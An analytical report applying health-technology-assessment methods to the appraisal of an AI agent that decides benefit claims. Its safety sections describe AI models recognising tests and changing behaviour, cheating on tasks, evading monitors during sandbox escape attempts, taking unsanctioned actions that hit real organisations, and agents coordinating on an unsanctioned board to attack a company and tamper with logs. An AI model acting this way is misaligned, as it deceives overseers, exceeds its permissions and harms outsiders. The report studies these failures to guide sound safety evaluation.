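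Spillover occurs when the comparison group receives some of the new treatment. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician could not realistically switch between working with and without the AI. Clinicians in the two groups still shared buildings and could discuss cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. In the benefits agency, caseworkers in the control group might start using chatbots or pick up habits from colleagues who check the agent's work.

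Spillover makes the two groups more alike. In a trial that looks for an improvement, this makes a new product harder to recommend, so an appraiser can regard it as a cautious error. In a non-inferiority trial, it makes a new product easier to recommend, because an agent that is worse than the caseworkers can appear to be about as good. The agency would therefore need to police its control group more strictly than the Kenyan researchers did.

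People may also refuse to join a control group. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly chose whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 programming tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Their organisation, METR (2026), then began a larger study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first study now seemed to finish 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR considers these results unreliable because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have helped most on the missing tasks, so the true gain may be larger.

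A benefits agency is in a better position because applicants do not time their claims according to who will decide them, and a computer allocates the claims, so caseworkers cannot hold any back. The agency should still run its trial early, before staff come to rely on the agent and resent losing it.

The developers in Becker and colleagues' study also believed, after finishing, that AI had made them 20% faster, which is a reason for caution about the time British officials reported saving with Copilot. METR (2026), which itself surveys AI users, considers such surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

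Results may also change as caseworkers get used to the agent. In the first weeks, they will not yet know which of its decisions need checking. After six months they may know, but they may also have stopped checking because most of the decisions are fine. The agency could leave the first month out of the main analysis and report later months separately, although a short trial would miss complacency that took a year to develop.

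Blinding means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. The Kenyan clinicians knew whether they had the AI, but the patients did not, and neither did the researchers who telephoned them or the doctors who judged whether treatment had failed. The agency could also blind the senior staff who re-decide claims to check the first decision, but it would first have to remove the written reasons from each file. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) found blinding impractical because the reviewer could recognise the AI's notes after reading a few pairs.

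### Studies of agents

The Swedish and Kenyan trials tested tools that support a clinician. The first METR study tested AI assistants for programmers. By the second, many of the developers were using coding agents, but they chose the tasks and were responsible for the result. Evidence on agents that work through a whole case is weaker, and much of it comes from medicine.

Hayat and colleagues studied Doctronic, a system of more than 100 cooperating AI agents that interviews a patient by text, proposes diagnoses and drafts a treatment plan. They examined 500 consecutive urgent care consultations from one week in March 2025. Doctronic's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was compatible with the clinician's in 99.2%. A physician reviewed 97 disagreements and preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9.

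Although the study tested a real agent with real patients, it provides little evidence about whether the agent is as good as a clinician. Each patient spoke to Doctronic first, and the clinician received its notes before the video call, so some of the agreement may come from clinicians following the AI. Another language model judged whether the plans matched. Most of the researchers worked for the company that makes Doctronic, and nobody followed the patients to see who recovered. If the benefits agency showed caseworkers the agent's draft and then counted how often they agreed with it, the draft could influence their decisions in the same way.

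*Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, by the cardiologist Topol, describes two papers in *Nature* that used separate comparison groups but simulated the patients. An agent called MIRA worked through 500 past emergency cases, with a second AI agent playing the patient, and got 87.8% of diagnoses right, compared with 78.1% for four doctors. AMIE, a Google system, handled 100 patients, played by actors, over three visits each. Specialists rated its management plans no worse than those of 21 primary care doctors. Topol notes that both studies used only text and clean data, and that the models are already obsolete.

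In the more recent *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), doctors did as well as or better than an AI "co-clinician" on every measure across 120 telehealth encounters. Doctors scored 84% on diagnosis and the AI scored 73%, but the confidence intervals overlap, and each of the four groups had only 30 encounters.

Some researchers have tested agents in working clinics. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to AMIE before an urgent care appointment, and their doctors could read a transcript or summary beforehand. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, the doctors said they had not had the chance to read either. The benefits agency's specification gives caseworkers 30 minutes to check each sampled decision, and this study suggests that a trial should record whether they use that time. In *Using secure artificial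 intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* (2026), Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues had agents judge whether blood cultures were appropriate. The agents had high sensitivity but low specificity, so they produced many false positives, and the wording of the prompt affected their answers.

None of these studies shows what happens to people when an agent decides their case in routine use. Topol would like a trial with three groups: AI alone, clinicians alone, and both together. The agency could do the same by adding a group in which caseworkers read and sign every draft. This would show how many errors full review prevents for the extra money it costs.

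### How many claims the trial needs

A trial needs enough claims to distinguish a real difference in error rates from luck. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the standard formula for the number of claims in each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. For error rates of 8% and 9.1%, the first term is about 10.5, the second is about 0.156, and the squared difference is 0.000121. This gives about 13,600 claims in each group, or 27,200 in total. The agency receives about 3,850 claims a week, so it would need about seven weeks of claims.

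| Situation | Claims per group | Weeks of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates of 8% and 9.1%, randomising claims | 13,600 | 7 |
| The same rates, randomising caseworkers | 21,800 | 11 |
| The same rates, counting only errors that appeals correct | 43,300 | 23, plus the wait for appeals |
| Error rates of 8% and 8.5%, randomising claims | 63,600 | 33 |
| Error rates of 8% and 10.5%, randomising claims | 2,800 | 1.5 |

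The last two rows matter because the 9.1% averages two possibilities, a small increase in errors and a large one. A trial would detect the large increase within two weeks but would need most of a year to confirm the small one. A non-inferiority trial avoids much of this difficulty. With a margin of 1.6 points and a true increase of 0.5 points, it would need about 13,100 claims per group to show that the increase is within the margin.

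The trial needs more claims if the agency randomises caseworkers or offices, because of clustering. Claims decided by the same caseworker tend to be alike, since a careless caseworker makes many mistakes. A second claim from the same caseworker therefore adds less information than a claim decided by someone else. To account for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per caseworker and ρ measures how alike they are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies that ρ is roughly 0.0056. If ρ is the same at the agency and it has 400 caseworkers, each would need to contribute about 109 claims.

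Assigning whole offices to each group gives much less precision than assigning caseloads. Suppose the agency has 100 offices and puts 50 in each group. If claims within an office are as alike as claims within a caseload (an intraclass correlation of 0.0056), each group can never provide more information than about 8,900 independent claims (50/0.0056), however long the trial runs. The agency would have to compare each office with its own earlier error rate to gain precision, or accept a less certain answer.

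The formula also works only if someone can identify the wrong decisions. Appeals reveal some of them, but they may take many months and will miss most wrongful awards, because few people appeal against a payment. If appeals correct only a third of wrong decisions, the observed error rates fall to 2.7% and 3.0%, and the required sample more than triples.

It would be faster for senior staff to re-decide every claim in the trial. At £60 a claim, this would cost about £1.6 million, which is large compared with the promised saving of £4 million a year. If they did it before the letters went out, the trial would cause few wrongful refusals. Senior staff make mistakes too, and experts can disagree considerably. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected nearly a third of code that their own projects had accepted. If two people independently re-decided some of the claims, the agency would know how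 much it could trust its measure of error.

### Using results from elsewhere

A trial this large is expensive, so the agency will want to know whether another organisation's results would do. Two studies of software developers suggest they may not. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomised 96 Google engineers to do a complex task with or without AI features, and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. Less than a year later, Becker and colleagues began the study that found AI slowed developers down. The results may both be correct, because the Google engineers all did the same set task, whereas the open-source developers worked on mature projects they had known for five years on average and may have needed less help. Paradis and colleagues also caution that their estimate may not apply to other tools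 or later dates.

HTA committees routinely ask whether the patients, staff and facilities in a trial resemble local ones. Study volunteers often differ from other people, and in the AMIE clinic study they tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, over half of whom were above 60. Hill and colleagues recommend that companies state which local conditions their evidence assumes, including staffing, data quality and links to other systems, and how they will test those assumptions after adoption. A benefits agency could use the same list with the benefit rules added, since testing an agent on one country's rules shows little about how it would apply another's.

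Even when conditions are similar, the appraiser must decide whether to carry over the agent's error rate from the trial or its error rate relative to caseworkers. HTA analysts often take the relative effect from a trial and apply it to the local rate. If the agent makes 14% more errors than caseworkers in the trial, an office where caseworkers get 12% of decisions wrong would expect the agent to get 13.7% wrong. This is reasonable for a tool that helps caseworkers, because the result still depends on how good they are. It may be quite wrong for an agent that replaces most of their work, which might get about 9.1% of decisions wrong in that office too, fewer than the local staff. But if the office's caseworkers make more mistakes because its claims are harder, the agent would probably make more mistakes there as well. The agency can have the same senior staff re-decide claims from several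 offices to find out whether the caseworkers or the claims explain the higher error rate.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

The most serious objection to trials is that they are too slow. Gommers and colleagues enrolled their first participants in April 2021 and published their main result in January 2026. If the earlier estimate that an evaluation stays useful for about five weeks is roughly right, even the agency's seven-week trial would finish too late. Agweyu and colleagues partly accept this criticism and describe their own result as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

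The agency can ask the vendor to freeze the agent during the trial, but it then needs a way to apply the result to later versions. Drug regulators sometimes accept a bridging study, a small study that links existing trial evidence to a new population or formulation. The agency could similarly run each new version on claims from the original trial, for which senior staff have already determined the right answers. Since both versions would decide the same claims, only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong would affect the comparison. If those were 4% of the total, about 4,200 claims would be enough to detect a rise of one percentage point in the error rate, compared with about 36,500 in a trial with two separate groups.

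This would take days, but the applicants in old claims cannot reply to the agent's letters, so the agency would not learn whether a new version asks clearer questions. Bean and colleagues' findings suggest that simulated applicants would be a poor substitute. The vendor might also train the next version on the stored claims if it could obtain them, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

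Another solution is to keep the trial running permanently. In platform trials, such as Britain's RECOVERY trial for Covid-19, medical researchers keep one comparison group going while they add and drop treatments. The agency could permanently send a random 5% of claims, or 10,000 a year, to caseworkers alone. At £20 extra per claim, this would cost £200,000 a year, plus £1.2 million if senior staff re-decided those claims and 10,000 of the agent's. Over a year, the agency could reliably detect a gap of about 1.3 percentage points or more between the agent and its caseworkers. Over three months, it could detect only a gap of about 2.6 points or more, so a harmful update would show up quickly only if it made the agent much worse. The yearly comparison would also average over every version of the agent used that year.

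The agency could instead look for evidence on a class of versions. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. An appraiser could use a trend like this to make a cautious prediction about the next model. The agency's own trial would not allow such a prediction, however many claims it included, because it would have tested only one agent.

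Merali's results also show that such a trend is hard to extend from one outcome to another. The quality of the models' own work rose with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of the work people did with their help stayed flat across models. AI also raised earnings per minute much less on tasks with several steps and outside tools than on analysis and writing, and the gain on the multi-step tasks could have been due to chance. Participants used a simple chat window with few tools, so the experiment did not test agents. To estimate a similar trend for agents, an agency would have to pool trials of several versions with other agencies, and they would all need to define a wrong decision the same way.

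## Judging safety when the agent may recognise the test

A trial of 27,200 claims would show the benefits agency how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes. It would reveal much less about rarer and far worse failures, such as sending thousands of applicants' medical reports to the wrong people. An HTA body can usually leave such dangers to others because it assumes that a regulator has already screened the product, that the product does not respond to being studied, and that harms mostly affect patients one at a time. All three assumptions are doubtful for a general AI agent.

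### Safety evidence without a regulator

NICE counts a medicine's side effects mainly to subtract them from its benefit. It rarely has to ask whether a drug is too dangerous for anyone to take, because the MHRA has already examined the drug.

Hill and colleagues would keep this division of labour for AI. In their proposed checklist, companies would describe existing regulatory and cybersecurity arrangements so that NICE can rely on them instead of repeating the work. This makes sense for a health service with a device regulator, but the vendor of a benefits agent would have little to enter under regulation unless legislators introduce approval-style rules for AI.

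The vendor would probably send documents from the developer of the underlying model instead. The safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes the claim that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is low. It also claims that catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from Anthropic's own use, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These claims concern Anthropic's models in general, so the agency would still need evidence about its own agent, with its own tools and access to records.

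The developer is also judging its own product. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is low. But he disputed another of the company's risk decisions and described marginal judgements of this sort as "a function of vibes". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before release, which provides a more independent view, but it is a government research organisation and not a licensing body.

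### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. An AI model processes every detail of its task, so it may infer from an implausibly tidy claim file that the claim is fictional.

AI agents now commonly recognise that they may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) brought together results from its tests of new models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

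Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, use a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, an appraiser cannot correct for the effect.

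Two experiments suggest that recognising a test can shift an agent's behaviour in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2. In one artificial task, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

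*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. On long tasks in which agents meet warnings or restrictions, all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. A false description shifted the results the opposite way from a true one. The line that peralice added also described what the benchmark measured, which may explain its large effect.

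Awareness can therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose that the benefits agent skips a required check in 1% of the claims it treats as tests and 4% of those it treats as real. If it treats 96% of the claims in an evaluation as tests, the agency will observe a rate of 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 4%, or about 1.1%. If it treats only 10% of claims in ordinary work as tests, the real rate will be 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 4% = 3.7%. More generally, the evaluation understates the failure rate by

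(a − b) × (u − t)

where a and b are the shares of claims the agent treats as tests in the evaluation and in ordinary work, t is its failure rate when it treats a claim as a test, and u is its failure rate when it does not. A larger sample would not help, because it would only make the agency more confident of the 1.1%.

The error disappears when a equals b, which happens if the evaluation looks exactly like ordinary work. A randomised trial on live claims comes close, because the applicants are real and nothing in the file needs to mention a trial. Benchmarks, reruns of old claims and staged emergencies are much more prone to the error. But the agency needs staged emergencies to find out what the agent does when something goes badly wrong, since it cannot create real ones.

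Reading the agent's written reasoning for signs of suspicion is only a partial check. In April 2026, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that an earlier Anthropic model had suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning this in its reasoning. OpenAI has found that its agents write much less reasoning when told a monitor is watching, according to 凤凰网科技.

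Agents can also make the reverse mistake and treat real people as part of a test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the evaluation in simulation, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. At the benefits agency, an agent might therefore handle a strange but genuine claim as if nobody would suffer from the result.

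### How this differs from the gap between trials and practice in medicine

Treatments often work less well in practice than in trials. Trial patients tend to take their tablets more reliably, staff monitor them more closely, and trials often exclude people with several illnesses. Patients may also change their habits because they know researchers are watching. An HTA committee could reasonably ask whether evaluation awareness is just another version of this problem.

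The main difference from medicine is that in a medical trial the people around the product change, while the product stays the same. Researchers can count missed doses, compare trial patients with ordinary ones, and usually guess which way the result will move. When an agent responds to a test, the product itself behaves differently, so the agency would have to blind the product rather than people. The agent's written reasoning may not show why its behaviour changed, and the effect can run in either direction. The next version may also respond differently, as the two versions of Fable did.

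Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them. Volkswagen wrote that software deliberately, whereas an agent may pick up similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. European regulators now also require emissions measurements on the road, and the agency likewise needs evidence of how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

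### Failures shared by every copy

One patient's rare side effect is usually unrelated to the next patient's, and HTA models generally assume this, although a contaminated batch can harm many patients at once. The benefits agency's 400 caseworkers also make mostly separate mistakes, but badly written guidance can mislead them all. Every copy of the agent, by contrast, runs the same model with the same instructions, so if one misreads a hospital's new report form, the copies in all 100 offices will misread it until someone notices.

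Averages hide this danger. Suppose one fault affects individual claims at random, at a rate of one in 2,000, so the agency sees about 100 cases a year, give or take 20. Another fault has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, but when it does it affects 5% of all claims, or 10,000 people. It also averages 100 cases a year. An economic model that used only the average would give the two faults equal weight, and a trial would almost certainly miss the second.

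Failure rates also depend heavily on conditions that many runs share. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts, which found four incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, after a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet while their instructions described a simulation. In the UK AISI evaluation, where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, the rate was 9 in 43. Because the models and tasks differed, comparing these rates does not show which model is safer, but it does show why an agency should not rely on a published rate without knowing the conditions behind it.

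### Failures between agents

Some failures arise only when agents interact. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, added in a summary of it that the agents had tried to tamper with logs.

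This was a hacking exercise, and agents that process benefit claims would have less opportunity to do anything similar. But the benefits agents would share a records system, where a note one agent leaves on a file becomes an instruction or evidence for the next. A safety test of a single agent would miss problems that spread this way. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports that investigators found spoofed material in 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agency should therefore store its logs where no agent can edit them.

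Teams of agents can also fail without breaking any rules. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one managing the project and eight writing code. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs, but no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The drop was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with two weaker ones.

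The same models ranked quite differently on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will do on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system,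 with power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents.

The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost, so the gaps may be smaller in everyday work. Still, a benefits agent could easily be a team in which one agent summarises medical reports, another applies the rules and a third writes the letter. Each might do its job correctly while none checks whether the refusal makes sense. The agency should test the whole team and ask the vendor which agent or person is responsible for that check.

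### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the agent handles 20,000 claims without a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is p per claim, the chance of this record is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or very nearly e^(−20,000p). This falls to 5% when 20,000p is about 3, so the agency can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3/20,000, or about one in 6,700.

If one disaster costs £10 million, the clean record is compatible with an expected loss of up to £1,500 a claim (3/20,000 × £10 million). The agent's expected net benefit is only £3.50 a claim once the agency has put a price on wrong decisions.

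The £1,500 is an upper limit, and the true figure may be close to zero. But even at a less pessimistic disaster rate, one that gave the agency a 50% chance of a clean record, the expected loss would be about £350 a claim. Adding more claims to the record would lower these figures only slowly.

| Claims without a disaster | Time needed | Highest rate still plausible | Highest expected loss per claim |
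|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 weeks | 1 in 6,700 | £1,500 |
| 200,000 | 1 year | 1 in 67,000 | £150 |
| 2 million | 10 years | 1 in 670,000 | £15 |
| 8.6 million | 43 years | 1 in 2.9 million | £3.50 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that each claim carries a separate chance of disaster. If disasters come from bad updates, the agency should count updates instead. After 12 updates without a disaster, it could rule out only risks above about 22% per update.

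The same arithmetic applies to drug trials, but a side effect mostly harms one patient at a time, which limits how much a rare event can add to the average. The agency would have to create such a limit itself. If it could restrict what the agent can do so that no single failure cost more than about £23,000, the highest plausible loss after 20,000 clean claims would fall to £3.50 per claim. Five weeks of evidence would then be enough to show what would otherwise take 43 years.

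### Deciding on safety first

The agency has no good way to include disasters in its economic model. Entering £1,500 a claim would make every other figure irrelevant, and leaving disasters out would amount to assuming they never happen. The agency should make a separate safety decision first, and calculate value for money only if the agent passes.

A separate safety decision takes time, and a committee that considers only safety may forget that existing practice can also go badly wrong. The agency might then reject an agent that leaks records less often than its own staff do. For common harms, the committee should therefore still compare the agent with caseworkers. For failures that could hit thousands of people at once, the agency would do better to set a maximum loss it is prepared to risk, because caseworkers working separately provide little evidence about such failures.

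Limits on permissions should come first, since they determine how much damage the agent can do. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. The agency's specification already confines the agent to the applicant's own file, and the agency could also cap how many letters the agent prepares before a caseworker checks a sample. The records system should enforce these limits, because written instructions may fail, and so may a second AI system that monitors the agent. In the weakest simulated sandbox that UK AISI used, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering the monitor, according to 凤凰网科技. The tested version had no safeguards and declined to try in 64% of runs, so the 45% figure does not predict how often a benefits agent would break its limits.

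After the incident with Mythos 5, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, restricted agents' internet access and began monitoring runs in real time (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, UK AISI, 2026).

The agency also needs adversarial testing, in which an outside team tries to make the agent fail. Testers might submit contradictory medical reports, forged documents or two applicants with the same name, and they should test several agents together. More realistic tests also help. When UK AISI simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company, models considered whether they were being tested much less often than they did with a standard tool. The team could also run each test twice, once with a line describing what it measures and once without. If the results differ, the agency cannot assume that either shows how the agent would behave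 in real use.

An appraiser should give more weight to bad behaviour in these tests than to good behaviour. UK AISI found that two Anthropic models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason for some caution, since an agent may fail a test because it misunderstood what the test was about. But investigating a false alarm takes the agency a few weeks, which is far less harmful than missing a real problem.

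Some evidence can come only from ordinary use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour safety review before using it widely inside the company, but that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The Institute concludes that developers should deploy such models in stages and renew the authorisation repeatedly. The agency should also ask for the underlying model's incident history, which incident-reporting laws may make easier to obtain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to investigate the causes of the worst ones.

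Requiring a safety decision before use is difficult because some of the best safety evidence comes from use. The agency can largely avoid this problem by approving a set of permissions instead of the agent as a whole. It could first let the agent prepare letters that caseworkers send, then let it send requests for documents, and only later let it issue decisions. Each new permission would need its own safety decision, because a clean record in drafting letters shows little about what the agent would do once it could send them.

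## Deciding whether the agent is worth its cost

Suppose the agent passes its safety decision, and the agency has capped the loss from any single failure so that the calculation can leave out rare disasters. The agency must then decide whether saving £20 a claim is worth 2,200 more wrong decisions a year. HTA committees routinely trade money against harm, though usually in the opposite direction, because most new medicines cost more than the old ones and work better.

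### How committees price a benefit

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health. Analysts score each state of health on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, then multiply the score by the time a patient spends in that state. Two years at 0.5 therefore count the same as one year at 1. The scores come from surveys in which thousands of members of the public judge how good or bad different states of health would be (NICE, 2025). Because the unit is the same for every disease, a committee can compare a hip operation with a cancer drug.

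The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a product divided by its extra benefit:

ICER = (C₁ − C₀) / (E₁ − E₀)

Here C is cost, E is benefit, 1 marks the new product and 0 marks the comparator. Suppose heart patients on current treatment live for 4 years at a quality of 0.7, which is 2.8 QALYs. On a new drug they live for 4.4 years at 0.75, or 3.3 QALYs. If the drug adds £15,500 to the cost of treating each patient, its ICER is £15,500 / 0.5, or £31,000 per QALY.

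The committee compares this with its cost-effectiveness threshold. Net monetary benefit combines the two in a single figure, with λ as the threshold:

NMB = λ × (E₁ − E₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

The heart drug fails at a threshold of £30,000, where its net monetary benefit is −£500 per patient, but passes at £35,000, where the benefit is £2,000.

The agent saves £20 and adds 0.011 wrong decisions per claim, so it saves about £1,820 for each extra wrong decision (£20 / 0.011). This ratio is easy to misread because the agency wants it to be high, whereas a committee appraising a better but more expensive drug wants a low ICER. Net monetary benefit avoids the confusion because a positive figure always favours the new product.

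### Where a threshold comes from

A threshold can reflect what the health service gives up or what the public is willing to pay. If the NHS has a fixed budget and spends £15,500 more on a heart patient, some other service goes without £15,500, and patients there lose some health. The threshold should then equal what it costs the NHS to produce a QALY with the last pounds it spends. Willingness to pay is how much other consumption people would give up for an extra year of health. It is a sensible guide to how large the NHS budget should be. But once Parliament has fixed that budget, funding a drug takes money from other patients, even if the public would be willing to pay for it.

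NICE's manual endorses the first approach. However, *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) reports that NICE's original range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY came from judgement, partly because nobody had yet measured what the NHS gives up. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites a later estimate that the NHS gains 773 QALYs for every £10 million it spends at the margin, or one for £12,936. The Department of Health and Social Care uses £15,000 per QALY in its impact assessments. At £12,936 per QALY, the £15,500 spent on the heart patient would have produced about 1.2 QALYs elsewhere, more than twice what the drug provides.

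In April 2026, NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold range rose to £25,000–£35,000. Ministers agreed to this as part of a trade deal that exempts British medicines from US tariffs for at least three years. NICE now recommends about 70 medicines a year and expects the change to add three to five. The new range applies only to technology appraisals, so for now it doesn't cover AI programs that NICE assesses by other routes. In *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds*, Bean, Monteil and Hewitt compared 12 recommendations made under the new range with 13 made under the old one and found that committees seem to be using the whole new range.

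Critics say the higher threshold will harm more patients than it helps. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill estimate that the whole deal, which also cuts the rebates that drug companies pay, will cost the English NHS £44.7 billion by the end of 2036. They calculate that diverting this money from other care would cause about 229,000 deaths.

*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that this figure leaves out the benefits of the medicines the money will buy. The estimate also rests on the assumption that the NHS would cut services of average historical productivity, when it might cut the least useful ones first. The same method would attribute 110,000 to 130,000 deaths to recent pay rises for resident doctors, though nobody describes those pay rises as causing mass deaths.

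These objections seriously weaken the headline number but do much less to defend the threshold. On the health department's own figure, a drug that only just passes at £35,000 displaces 2.3 QALYs for each one it provides. *Beyond the margin* (2026) puts the average cost of an NHS QALY at £30,300 to £44,150. That average gives the new range little support, because it includes care that maintains dignity but adds few QALYs, and the NHS would be unlikely to cut that care to pay for a drug.

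A better defence is that the threshold now serves aims besides health. *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, suggests that elected ministers should arguably set the threshold because it ought to reflect public goals such as attracting innovation. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that if a trade negotiation sets the threshold, analysis risks becoming "performative rather than informative". The benefits agency could face a similar problem if a minister who had already promised the savings also chose the value assigned to a wrong decision. The agency should publish that value, with reasons, before it sees the trial results.

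### What could replace the QALY

The agency's most obvious measure is cost per correct decision. Caseworkers cost £60 a claim and get 92% right, which is £65 per correct decision. The agent costs £40 and gets 90.9% right, which is £44. But this measure favours low cost too heavily, because it divides total cost by total output. At the same £40 a claim, an agent that got 30% of decisions wrong would cost £57 per correct decision and still beat the caseworkers. The saving per extra wrong decision, £1,820, avoids this fault, but it counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful award as equally bad, and managers still need some other way to decide whether £1,820 is enough.

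Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect into pounds. British departments already do this under the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. A minister can then compare an agent that handles benefits claims with a new road, which would be impossible if the agent's effects were measured only in correct decisions. But somebody has to choose the prices, and effects that are hard to price tend to be left out.

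Wellbeing research can supply some of those prices. The Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing uses the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The guidance values a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a wrongful refusal lowers an applicant's life satisfaction by half a point for the 20 weeks it takes to win an appeal, the loss is 0.19 of a WELLBY, or about £2,500.

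A wrongful award costs less than a wrongful refusal because the payment itself is a transfer from taxpayers to the applicant, which economists don't count as a cost to society. Suppose that discovering the mistake and recovering the debt costs £500. If the agent's extra errors are split equally between refusals and awards, they cost £1,500 each on average.

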